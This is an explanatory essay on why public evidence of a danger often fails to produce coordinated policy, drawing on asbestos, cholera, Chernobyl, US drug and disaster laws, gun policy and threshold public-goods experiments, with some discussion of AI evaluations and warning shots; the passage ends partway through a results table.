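# Why visible evidence of a risk often fails to produce a coordinated response

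## What are visible evidence and coordinated response?

Societies often learn of a danger long before they act together to reduce it. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that a government doctor had examined asbestos dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged, glass-like particles. She added that the dust had proved harmful wherever it hung in the air indoors. The British government did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998. By then, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom, and western Europe could expect another 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers over the next 35 years.

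Historians and political scientists have traced similar delays in tobacco, leaded petrol and climate change; the ozone layer is the usual counterexample. People who work on AI policy now argue over which of these histories AI will follow. Here, evidence of a harm counts as visible when it is public and outsiders can check it. A response is coordinated when several parties that could act independently, such as firms, agencies or states, change what they do under a common rule or agreement.

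Coordination is hard partly because many of the benefits at stake are public goods, such as an intact ozone layer. Nobody can keep others from enjoying a public good, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. Public goods invite free riding, which means enjoying the benefit without contributing to it. The result is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all acted, but each does better by leaving others to act. More evidence does not remove the temptation, since a government can be fully persuaded that a danger is real and still prefer that its neighbours deal with it. A distributive conflict, which is a fight over who bears the losses from a policy, can also block action, even where everyone trusts everyone else to comply.

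### Kinds of evidence

In 1854, the physician John Snow used a statistical association to argue that a London water pump was spreading cholera. About 500 people in one parish had died of the disease in ten days. Snow investigated 83 of the deaths and found that virtually all of the dead had drawn their water from the Broad Street pump. He could not explain how the water killed them, and Robert Koch did not announce the discovery of the cholera bacterium until thirty years later. When the evidence is an association, people can always argue that something else was the cause.

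Physical measurements leave less room for dispute. On 28 April 1986, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation. A reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, had exploded two days earlier. According to the newsletter The Option Space, Moscow acknowledged the accident only under Swedish pressure. A reading like this establishes that something in the world has changed, but not how many people will fall ill.

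In a sudden disaster, the harm itself is the evidence. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that moves a problem up the political agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) adopts Thomas Birkland's stricter definition, which adds that the event must be fairly rare, that its actual or possible harms must fall on a definable place or community, and that policymakers and the public must learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland writes of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will hold attention. Indicators, by contrast, are statistics that track a problem as it grows. By the strict definition, COVID-19 was not a focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic and this one unfolded over months.

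A near miss is an event that could have been a disaster but did little damage. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) stress that luck prevented the disaster. People can therefore conclude either that the danger is serious or that the defences held. The study's main result, which the security writer Bruce Schneier highlighted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), is that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then underestimate the danger and take more risk. Aviation addresses this through international rules that require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that the rules and databases covering AI incidents disagree on whether a near miss counts as an incident.

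The last kind of evidence is a test result about a harm that has not happened. A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, and is usually run before or soon after release. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane and colleagues (2023) separate tests for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattack, from "alignment evaluations", which test whether a model tends to use its capabilities for harm. They expected both to become critical for keeping policymakers informed. But a test has no victims, and a sceptic can reply, with some basis, that a model will behave differently outside the laboratory. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, found that current tests often fail to anticipate real-world performance, and the OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* gives inflated scores as one reason.

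### The chain from evidence to response

Eight links connect a harm to a coordinated response: detection, attribution, acceptance, attention, a proposal, a binding rule, compliance, and agreement between states. The response can fail at any of them.

Detection means that somebody notices the harm and records it, but the records can mislead. Databases of AI incidents grow as more people use AI, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that, without information about how widely the systems are used, readers will probably conclude that AI is becoming more hazardous when it is becoming more common. Attribution means establishing what caused the harm, with enough evidence to satisfy those who must act. Investigators could trace the Chernobyl fallout of 1986 to a Soviet reactor by its radioactive signature. Whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory is still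 in dispute, and The Option Space lists that dispute among the barriers to the kind of quick technical cooperation that followed Chernobyl.

Decision-makers accept a finding when they treat it as settled enough to act on. How much proof that should take is a political question. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) observe that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. They propose that the first rules for AI should be ones that produce evidence, and do not conclude that governments should care less about it.

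Attention is scarce, and many disasters never get enough of it to mobilise anyone. Even when attention comes, it may achieve nothing. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings, which reach the political agenda but do not often change policy. Somebody also needs to have a workable proposal ready while the attention lasts. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on possible AI disasters, notes that the policies adopted after a crisis are often the ones that are ready and look easy.

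A binding rule makes the proposal a legal duty, and compliance means that the people under that duty carry it out. Good intentions are a poor substitute for a binding rule that people follow. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines fairly, fell short partly because wealthy countries secured a disproportionate share of the supply. When the harm or the industry crosses borders, states must also agree with one another. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which took them more than three years to finish. The United States stayed out, and the treaty has no direct means of enforcement.

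The links need not come in this order, so the chain works better as a checklist for locating a failure than as a timetable. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the influential "garbage can" model of 1972, in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways. Snow's pump fits this model well, because the parish authorities acted without his belief being accepted. They took the handle off the day after he recommended it, although the General Board of Health saw "no reason to adopt" the belief and the Royal College of Physicians called it untenable.

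### A scale of response

"The government responded" can mean a day of testimony or a worldwide ban. A scale with six levels keeps such cases apart.

| Level | What it commits anyone to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hearing or inquiry | Nothing beyond a record or a report | The Kemeny Commission, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania (1979) |
| 2. Voluntary standard | Whatever the firms choose to hold each other to | The US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (1979) |
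| 3. Non-binding declaration or plan | A stated aim that governments share | The international Action Plan after the Fukushima nuclear accident (2011) |
| 4. Binding law in one jurisdiction | Legal duties within a state, a country or the European Union | The US Oil Pollution Act (1990), after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill |
| 5. Binding treaty without enforcement | Legal duties between states, with no penalty for breach | The WHO Pandemic Agreement (2025) |
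| 6. Enforced treaty | Legal duties between states, with penalties | The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987), which includes trade sanctions |

The levels describe legal form, which is an imperfect guide to effect. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations was voluntary, yet it inspected plants rigorously and shared performance scores among its members, and the industry copied it worldwide after Chernobyl. The two binding conventions that states concluded within five months of Chernobyl rank higher on the scale, but they cover early notification and assistance after an accident and do not make reactors safer. A national ban on a poison may also save more lives than a weak treaty about it. Nor does a new law prove that a government has learned anything. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters do little more than send extra money to existing programmes.

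### Warning shots, fire alarms and Sputnik moments

A warning shot is an event, short of catastrophe, that shows that a much larger harm is possible. Usage varies a good deal, as AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) acknowledges. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Warning shot* reserves the term for a global catastrophe that raises concern and so lowers the risk of a worse one. The Option Space uses the term more broadly, for anything that draws attention to extreme future risks, so the release of ChatGPT in 2022 arguably qualifies.

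The essayist Gwern doubts that "warning shot" describes a kind of event, calling it "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person can see an event as a warning while another sees it as a minor bug that engineers can easily patch. This is a problem for anyone who expects a future warning shot to persuade doubters, because the doubters themselves would have to conclude that the event was a warning.

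The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave "fire alarm" a narrower meaning in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argues that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, but that it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He cites a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone and 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned apathy. Yudkowsky claims that no development in AI will serve as such an alarm.

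Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, agrees that there is some important bias but rejects Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms. People frequently ignore real alarms, and in one experiment participants kept filling out questionnaires while one sounded. If Grace is right, both the lack of a fire alarm for AI and the arrival of one would matter less than Yudkowsky supposed.

A Sputnik moment, named after the Soviet satellite of 1957, is an event that makes a country realise a rival has a technological ability it lacks. The natural reaction is to try to catch up. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* therefore lists "backlash" among its conditions for a successful warning shot, meaning that the event must turn people against further AI development. In one of its hypothetical cases, a drone running AI-written software defeats ten drones running the best earlier software. Some observers would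 find that frightening, but a defence ministry might well want to buy such drones, so the event could be a warning shot for some countries and a Sputnik moment for others.

### Quick responses, and bad ones

Nobody has counted how often visible evidence fails to produce a response, so "often fails" can only mean that failure recurs across well-documented hazards. The European Environment Agency's fourteen case studies are all what it calls false negatives, hazards that governments treated as harmless until evidence of harm emerged. Because the cases were chosen that way, they can show how responses fail but not how often. Some responses were quick. London removed the pump handle within a day, the Chernobyl conventions took five months, and international collaboration contained the SARS virus within four months in 2003. Early prevention is also easy to overlook. In the early 1970s the United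 States banned meat from sheep and goats infected with scrapie, a brain disease, from the animal and human food chain, which may have helped it avoid mad cow disease. Some of the quick responses demanded little. Removing the pump handle took one local authority and inconvenienced some residents, and a duty to warn neighbouring countries is a small burden.

Acting quickly can also be a mistake. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner (2013) collected 88 cases that critics had described as over-regulation. They judged that only four were regulatory false positives, where an authority acted and good evidence later showed that the suspected risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the science on another third was still unsettled, so four is best read as a minimum. Cox (2007) had already criticized an earlier version of this count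 in *Regulatory False Positives*. He wrote that, among other faults, it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, so it could label a nonexistent risk "real".

One of the four is the American swine flu programme of 1976. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the supposed cause of the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests suggested that more than 200 soldiers had caught it, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). David Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control at the time. By March, most members of its advisory committee wanted to vaccinate the whole population as soon as possible. President Ford agreed and committed $135 million, but the pandemic never came. About 40 million of 200 million Americans had the injection, and more than 450 people developed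 Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing disorder, according to Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak*.

One committee member suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a clearer sign of a pandemic appeared. The minutes show no real discussion of the idea, but by some accounts Sencer and a few colleagues talked it over during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. That had happened in 1957, when doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses by the time massive outbreaks arrived.

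## Does a disaster change minds, votes and laws?

Disasters attract attention fairly reliably, but whether they also change beliefs, elections and laws depends largely on what was in place beforehand. The idea that a bad enough event will force governments to act is old and popular. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) call it the disaster-reform hypothesis and describe external shocks as the dominant theoretical explanation for policy change, but their data do not support the hypothesis.

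### How attention becomes policy

The standard account comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which describes three streams that flow mostly independently of one another. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials learn of them from statistics, the results of existing programmes and focusing events such as disasters. The policy stream holds the proposals that specialists have worked out, sometimes years earlier. The politics stream consists of the party balance, the demands of interest groups and what elected officials take the national mood to be. A law can pass during a policy window, a short period when attention, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. On this account a disaster supplies attention and perhaps a change of mood, but somebody else has to supply the proposal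 and the party in power has to support it.

Thomas Birkland, who gave the focusing event its strict definition, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998). He found that most such events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. Interest groups also mobilise, and some try to contain the issue. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, people variously blamed an act of God, a drunken captain and government interference. These explanations imply different remedies, or none in the case of an act of God.

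According to DeLeo and colleagues, an event's influence on policy depends on its suddenness, its severity, how people frame the problem, and which institutions are already responsible for it. Suddenness helps because officials can say that nobody could have foreseen the event, which lets them support reform without admitting fault. The same review cites flood research in which single events tended not to create opportunities for policy change, while experience built up over several events did.

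In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle, in which the public discovers a problem with alarm and then gradually loses interest as the costs of solving it become clear, even if the problem is no smaller. Birkland accepts this rise and fall but argues that institutions created during the alarm can outlast it. The Exxon Valdez spill ended a long deadlock in Congress, and the resulting Oil Pollution Act of 1990 remained in force after most people had stopped thinking about tankers. If both men are right, a lasting response depends heavily on passing a law before people start arguing over who will pay for it.

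Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones looked at much longer periods. Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, holds that policy barely changes for years and then changes in bursts. While few people are watching a field, the officials, firms and experts who run it can keep things as they are. When attention rises, much of it is critical, the public image of the policy worsens, and newcomers with other ideas get a hearing. Japanese disaster law roughly fits this pattern. According to *Timescape of disaster risk governance in contemporary Japan*, the legislature passed many laws between 1960 and 1964 and then made few changes until 1995. New laws and amendments multiplied after the Kobe earthquake that year and again after the earthquake and tsunami of 2011, when more than fifteen related laws passed within two months.

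All these accounts are easier to apply to a law that has passed than to one that nobody has voted on yet. This is especially true of Kingdon's windows, because the clearest sign that a window was open is that a law passed. We can still use past cases to check one prediction of these theories, that the content of a law passed after a disaster should mostly predate the disaster.

### Two drug laws that were already waiting

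The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fit that claim well. Under the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, a company could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was safe. In 1933 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) backed a bill to replace the act, and Congress argued over successive versions for the next five years.

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and nobody at the company had tested the mixture for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Federal inspectors could seize the product only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. President Roosevelt signed a replacement drug law in June 1938. Most of the law had been developed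 over the previous five years, but the deaths led to an added requirement that manufacturers show a new drug to be safe before selling it.

The 1962 drug law grew out of hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver began in 1959, mainly about high prices. By the summer of 1962, a Senate committee had removed much of the substance of his bill. Then in July the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. Congress passed a strengthened bill without a dissenting vote, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

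The law's best-known provision requires manufacturers to prove that a drug works. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, but it was dangerous, and Kelsey had been able to keep it off the market under the 1938 law. So the scandal led Congress to pass a remedy for a somewhat different problem, because that remedy was in the bill. Despite the scandal, Congress left out the measures against high prices, which Kefauver had cared about most and the industry opposed.

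These two cases are both successes, so they don't show how often a bill is already waiting when a scandal breaks and still fails. A comparison between earthquakes and hurricanes in the United States is a little more informative because it includes failures. Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, matched a series of laws to the earthquakes that prompted them. The Long Beach earthquake of 1933 wrecked schools, and California passed the Field Act on school buildings the same year. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 led within two years to state laws on building near faults and on hospital safety. The Mexico City earthquake of 1985 led California to pass a law on essential buildings in 1986. Birkland could find only one hurricane with comparable influence on state policy, Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992.

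Much of the difference comes from how many experts were ready to press for action. Earthquakes had a large community of engineers and seismologists who had pressed for a national programme and got one in 1977. The hurricane field had far fewer such people, and its federal wind programme dates only from 2004. Birkland offers other reasons. Earthquakes come without warning, which makes people dread them more. Engineers can also do much of the work of making buildings safer from earthquakes, whereas protection against hurricanes relies on limits to where people may build, which are generally unpopular. California's expertise took a long time to accumulate, and local boosters responded to the earthquakes of 1906 and 1925 with a good deal of denial.

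A policy window can also lead to a bad reform. Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009) examines how the attacks of September 11, 2001 changed American emergency management. He judges that the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon was reasonably good, and that the real failures were in areas such as intelligence and immigration control. Congress nevertheless moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into a new Department of Homeland Security and took away its preparedness functions. Attention to natural hazards fell. Congress returned those functions in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. Birkland concedes that FEMA was already in decline before the attacks and that Katrina might have overwhelmed any agency. Even so, as he argues, little in the attacks themselves called for this particular reform.

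### Do countries hit by worse disasters change more?

Testing the disaster-reform hypothesis requires starting with disasters, including those that did not lead to reform, whereas case studies tend to start with a law and work back to its cause. Nohrstedt and colleagues studied 85 countries that had reported their progress under a United Nations framework for reducing disaster risk. Each government scored itself from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and preparedness. The researchers averaged the scores for 2007–2011 and for 2011–2015 and used the difference to measure policy change. They then compared this change with the number of natural hazard events in 2007–2011 and with the deaths, people affected and economic losses. They measured each country's disasters against its own long-term average, because a flood that would be exceptional in one country is routine in another.

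About three-quarters of the countries reported improvement, but countries that had suffered more or worse disasters than usual did not improve more than the others. The correlations were very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. The result held for all four measures of disaster, for baselines of 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, and after controlling for national income, starting scores and type of hazard.

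Averages can hide cases in which a disaster mattered. Chile's economic losses were 5.47 times its thirty-year average, and its policy score rose by 0.85, the second-largest rise. Japan's score did not change, although its losses were 3.40 times its average, largely because of the 2011 tsunami and the nuclear accident at Fukushima.

Japan's zero is hard to reconcile with the fifteen laws it passed in two months. One explanation is that many of those laws aimed at a swift recovery rather than at reducing the next disaster's damage. Japan may also have already given itself high marks, or the officials filling in the form may not have counted the new laws. Self-reported scores are weak evidence, although governments had little reason to inflate these because no money or penalty depended on them. Timing is another problem. If a government suffered a flood in 2008 and reformed in 2009, its reform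 would be included in the starting score and would not show up as a change. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that disasters usually bring large and lasting policy changes, but weaker reason to doubt that they bring quick ones.

*Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) linked 673 disasters to 3,604 measures that city governments reported in 2018 and 2019. Although cities are closer to the damage than national governments are, the overall effects were again limited, and only recent disasters had any effect. Costly disasters led to more measures against the same kind of hazard, but only in countries with stable politics and officials appointed on merit. Deaths made little difference. Where disasters were more frequent, cities took fewer measures against hazards that had not recently struck, so a city that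 has just flooded may be paying less attention to heat.

### Votes

Elections might explain why governments do so little before a disaster. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined data on disaster damage, federal spending and presidential votes in the 3,141 US counties, leaving out Alaska where county results were missing. It covered the five elections from 1988 to 2004 and controlled for each county's usual leanings and for national swings.

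Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. Raising that spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Payments to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, won votes, but relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. Voters also did not reward spending on preparedness, even for projects that an administration began and finished within one term. It is therefore unlikely that presidents go unrewarded for preparedness only because the benefits arrive after they have left office.

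Preparedness was nonetheless a much better investment. By the study's estimate, 1% more preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, prevented about $49 million of damage in the next election cycle, or $7.37 per dollar spent. Including later years raised the estimate to about $15 per dollar, after allowing for interest and the gradual wear of flood defences and similar projects. This is an average over past projects, and the next one might be worth less if the government had already built the most useful ones. Even so, between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

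In the study, when damage in a county rose, federal relief spending there rose too, but preparedness spending did not rise significantly. Of the study's results, this one bears most directly on the hypothesis that disasters lead to reform.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters do care about prevention, contrary to the usual inference. In two large national surveys, a large majority of Americans wanted more spending on prevention, preferred it to relief, and said they would reward candidates for it. Respondents held these views even when the researchers presented arguments for putting relief first, and when prevention meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Many brought up prevention before they were asked about it. Because people may not vote the way they answer surveys, the researchers also looked at ballot measures on disaster prevention,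 and found that these passed as often as others.

The two studies can both be right. Healy and Malhotra measured what presidents gained at the polls, not what voters wanted. Gilens and colleagues suggest that many voters never hear about prevention, whereas relief is televised. They also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. If the problem is a lack of information, a politician who publicised a flood barrier might get some credit for it. But past election results still give incumbents little reason to try, so little changes until somebody tests the idea.

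### Gun laws after mass shootings

*The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin, 2020) is a better guide to politically contested risks than research on natural disasters. It uses more than 20,000 gun bills from American state legislatures over 25 years to compare states in the year after a mass shooting with other states and years. A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced by about 15%, and the rise tended to be larger when the shooting got more media coverage. Mass shootings account for a small share of gun deaths, so legislators were responding to them far more strongly than to ordinary homicides.

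A mass shooting led Republican-controlled state legislatures to pass considerably more laws that loosened gun restrictions. The study found no significant effect on the laws passed by Democratic-controlled legislatures. Many Republican legislators sincerely think that more armed citizens would stop more attackers, so they saw the shooting as an argument for a policy they already favoured. An event can therefore strengthen whichever side is already in power, even when its opponents expect the event to prove them right.

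It also complicates the common remark that school shootings capture attention and change nothing. DeLeo and colleagues attribute the lack of change to groups that, on bitterly disputed issues, flood the debate with their own version of the problem to crowd out their opponents. In some states, though, one version won. Preparation may affect which side wins later. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected advocates of stricter gun control to have specific policies ready whenever the issue returned to the news. The same article reports that more than 400 cities and towns had passed resolutions opposing enforcement of new gun restrictions, so the other side was preparing too.

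### Beliefs

Experiencing a disaster may change opinions first and laws later. California's wildfires offer a good test, because where they burn in a given year is partly due to chance. In *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas*, Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) used votes rather than surveys, studying four ballot measures across three elections. All four would have imposed costs on voters or businesses. One, in 2006, proposed taxing oil producers to fund $4 billion of clean energy spending. Support for such measures rose by 5 to 6 percentage points among people living within 5 kilometres of a recent wildfire.

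That rise is enough to decide a close vote, but it appeared in Democratic areas and not in Republican ones. According to a policy summary by the 2035 Initiative, experience raised support only among voters who already accepted climate science. Evidence of a harm seems to have increased support among people who agreed about its cause and changed little among the others.

Some evidence points the other way. Votes by area cannot show which individuals changed their minds, so a Stanford team led by Iris Hui surveyed 1,042 people. According to Stanford News, the survey suggested that personal experience of wildfire may narrow the gap between the parties. The voting and survey results may concern different policies, since a Republican whose neighbour's house has burned down could well support measures to protect homes from fire and still oppose a tax on oil.

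Peter Howe and colleagues reviewed 73 papers on weather and climate opinion in *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (2019). They found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect of local temperatures and extreme weather on opinion. The papers measured such different things that they were hard to compare. Nothing in the review suggests that a run of bad summers will produce agreement by itself.

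Near misses encourage people to take more risk and can also protect the reputation of whoever was in charge. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to judge the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure through luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a lucky escape as after a success, and lower after a failure. In another experiment, participants decided whether to keep driving a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew that earlier drives had ended without harm were more willing to take the risk.

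Thalidomide was largely a near miss for the United States, but it still led to a law, presumably because Americans could see the harm it had done in Europe, where it had gone on sale. When a near miss harms nobody anywhere, people can see only the lucky escape.

### Repeated disasters and slow ones

Repeated disasters might bring about change when a single one does not. The flood research that DeLeo and colleagues cite gives some grounds for hope, as do California's earthquakes. But people can also get used to bad news. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a paper published online by May 2026, used Google searches to track interest in 18 hurricanes over a year: six before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during and six after. Public attention was significantly lower during the pandemic and stayed lower afterwards. The paper attributes the decline to a flood of information,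 misinformation and political polarisation.

The decline may be real even if the explanation is wrong. Each group has only six hurricanes, and hurricanes differ greatly in strength and in how many people they reach. Search habits also changed over those years, as people got more of their news from other places. The paper measures searches, not legislation, so it cannot show that public numbness leads to fewer laws. But it does weaken the assumption that each new disaster adds to the pressure left by the last.

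Slow disasters may have no single day on which everyone becomes alarmed. COVID-19 filled the news and the congressional agenda for months, although it failed most of Birkland's tests for a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues counted eleven American laws passed in response between March and the third quarter of 2020, including an $8.3 billion package for public health and a $2 trillion package of economic relief. All of them dealt with the immediate damage, and none changed existing institutions to prevent another pandemic. The data end while the pandemic was still going on, which is early to look for deeper reforms. Still, the pattern resembles the one Healy and Malhotra found in county spending, where relief came first and prevention came later, if at all.

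A Slowly developing threat can still lead to policy change. The avian influenza outbreak that began in 2003 lasted several years and never infected more than 120 people in a year. American officials used the time to revise the government's arrangements for health emergencies and the liability rules for vaccines. They had indicators and a plausible forecast but no deaths at home, roughly the conditions in which theories of focusing events would predict no action. It helped that preparing for influenza did not require anyone to give up a profitable business.

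### Attention without law

A disaster's most reliable effect is on attention, though there are exceptions. DeLeo and colleagues compared disease outbreaks between 1995 and 2020 with entries in the Congressional Record. COVID-19 and avian influenza had clear effects, SARS had a weaker one, and the 2014 Ebola epidemic, swine influenza and the smaller Ebola outbreaks had none that the researchers could distinguish from chance. Beliefs change less, and the changes follow existing divisions. Binding rules are the least dependable result. Where a disaster did produce a protective law, as with the two drug laws and California's earthquake codes, people had usually spent years preparing the proposal or building the expertise behind it. They usually also had enough votes, or few enough opponents, to pass it while the public was still paying attention.

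## Why do parties who agree on a danger still fail to act together?

A legislature can bind a whole country by majority vote, including those who voted against the law, but no institution can bind states this way. Each government has to choose to join an agreement, so the temptation to free ride is hard to remove. Firms and citizens are often in a similar position before a law exists.

### Group size and concentrated interests

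In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often do not organise to pursue it, although many scholars had assumed they would. A member who pays towards a common goal bears the whole cost but gets only a small share of the benefit, and in a large group one person's payment makes no noticeable difference. Olson concluded that large groups usually stay unorganised unless somebody can compel members to pay or offer them "selective incentives", which are rewards that non-members cannot have. Trade unions, for example, have offered members insurance and have often made membership a condition of employment.

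Small groups can act together more easily because one member may gain enough to pay for the whole effort alone. This helps explain why a small industry can defeat a much larger public. Suppose a rule would cost each of five firms $20 million a year and save each of 100 million people $3 a year. The public would gain three times what the firms would lose. But each firm has $20 million a year at stake, while no citizen has reason to spend more than $3 a year to support the rule.

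The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell qualified Olson's claim about size in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), arguing that the effect of size depends on costs. Large groups do worse if a good costs more when more people share it. But if it costs about the same for a thousand people as for a million, large groups may do better, because they are more likely to include a few members who both care a great deal and can afford to pay.

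### One game in three versions

Economists study the problem with the public-goods game, in which each player decides whether to pay for something that benefits everyone. Suppose each of ten identical states can act against a danger at a cost of 10 to itself, and each act gives every state, including the one that acts, a benefit of 5. One act produces a total benefit of 50 for a cost of 10. But the state that acts gets back only 5, so it ends up worse off than if it had done nothing, whatever the other nine do.

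Nobody acts, although if all ten did, each would pay 10 and receive 50, a gain of 40. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would.

Now suppose that the danger has a threshold. If fewer than six states act, a catastrophe follows and every state loses 50. Acting no longer brings any benefit except preventing the catastrophe. If exactly six are acting, none of them wants to stop, because it would save 10 and lose 50. None of the other four wants to start, because the six have already prevented the catastrophe. If no state is acting, however, a state that starts alone loses 10 by acting and still loses 50 in the catastrophe.

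The game therefore has two kinds of stable outcome, in which either exactly six states act or none do. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no state can do better by changing only its own choice. The states now have to coordinate, since each of the six will act if it expects the other five to. They can still disagree about which six should act, because there are 210 ways to choose six states out of ten and every state would rather be one of the four that do not act.

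In the last version, nobody knows how many states must act, and the number is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. Each state that acts lowers the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Since the catastrophe would mean a loss of 50 for each state, a state that acts again gives up 10 for an expected gain of 5. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so no state acts and the catastrophe is certain, although the ten states could have prevented it by giving up 10 each.

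The uncertainty has to be fairly large to have this effect. If the number needed were somewhere between five and eight, the eighth act would cut the risk by a quarter, which is worth 12.5 to the state that acts, so eight states acting would be stable. With more than five equally likely values, the last state to act would lose more than it gained. But if each state stood to lose 200 instead of 50, a tenth of the risk would be worth 20, and every state would act even if the others did nothing. In principle, a large enough danger can lead states to act even when they don't know where the threshold is.

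### Testing thresholds in the laboratory

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) ran a threshold game with 30 groups of six students. Each student had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group's total reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing everything. The chance of loss, which players knew from the start, was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the rest.

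Five of the ten groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, as did one group at 50% and none at 10%. The failures at 10% made financial sense, because a player who paid nothing would keep €36 on average, while one who paid a fair share of the target would keep only €20. At 90%, paying nothing left an average of €4. Half the groups still failed, mostly by small amounts, even though they knew the threshold and the cost of reaching it.

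In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that uncertainty about how much players would lose by missing a threshold did not affect cooperation, but uncertainty about where the threshold was made cooperation collapse. This finding weakens the hope that more research on a danger will bring governments together, because much of that research is about how bad the harm would be.

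In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then tested how much uncertainty about the threshold a group could tolerate. In their experiment, 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, and every member lost €15 if the group's total fell below the threshold. Before buying, players made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of their own contributions.

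The threshold was either 150 chips or a number drawn at random from a range centred on 150. To buy 150 chips, players had to spend an average of €6 each, on ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. According to the theory, cooperation should hold only if the range is narrower than 15.8 chips. That figure is the €15 loss divided by €0.95, which is the price of an expensive chip minus the €0.05 the buyer gets back.

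| Threshold (chips) | Groups that avoided the loss, out of 10 | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
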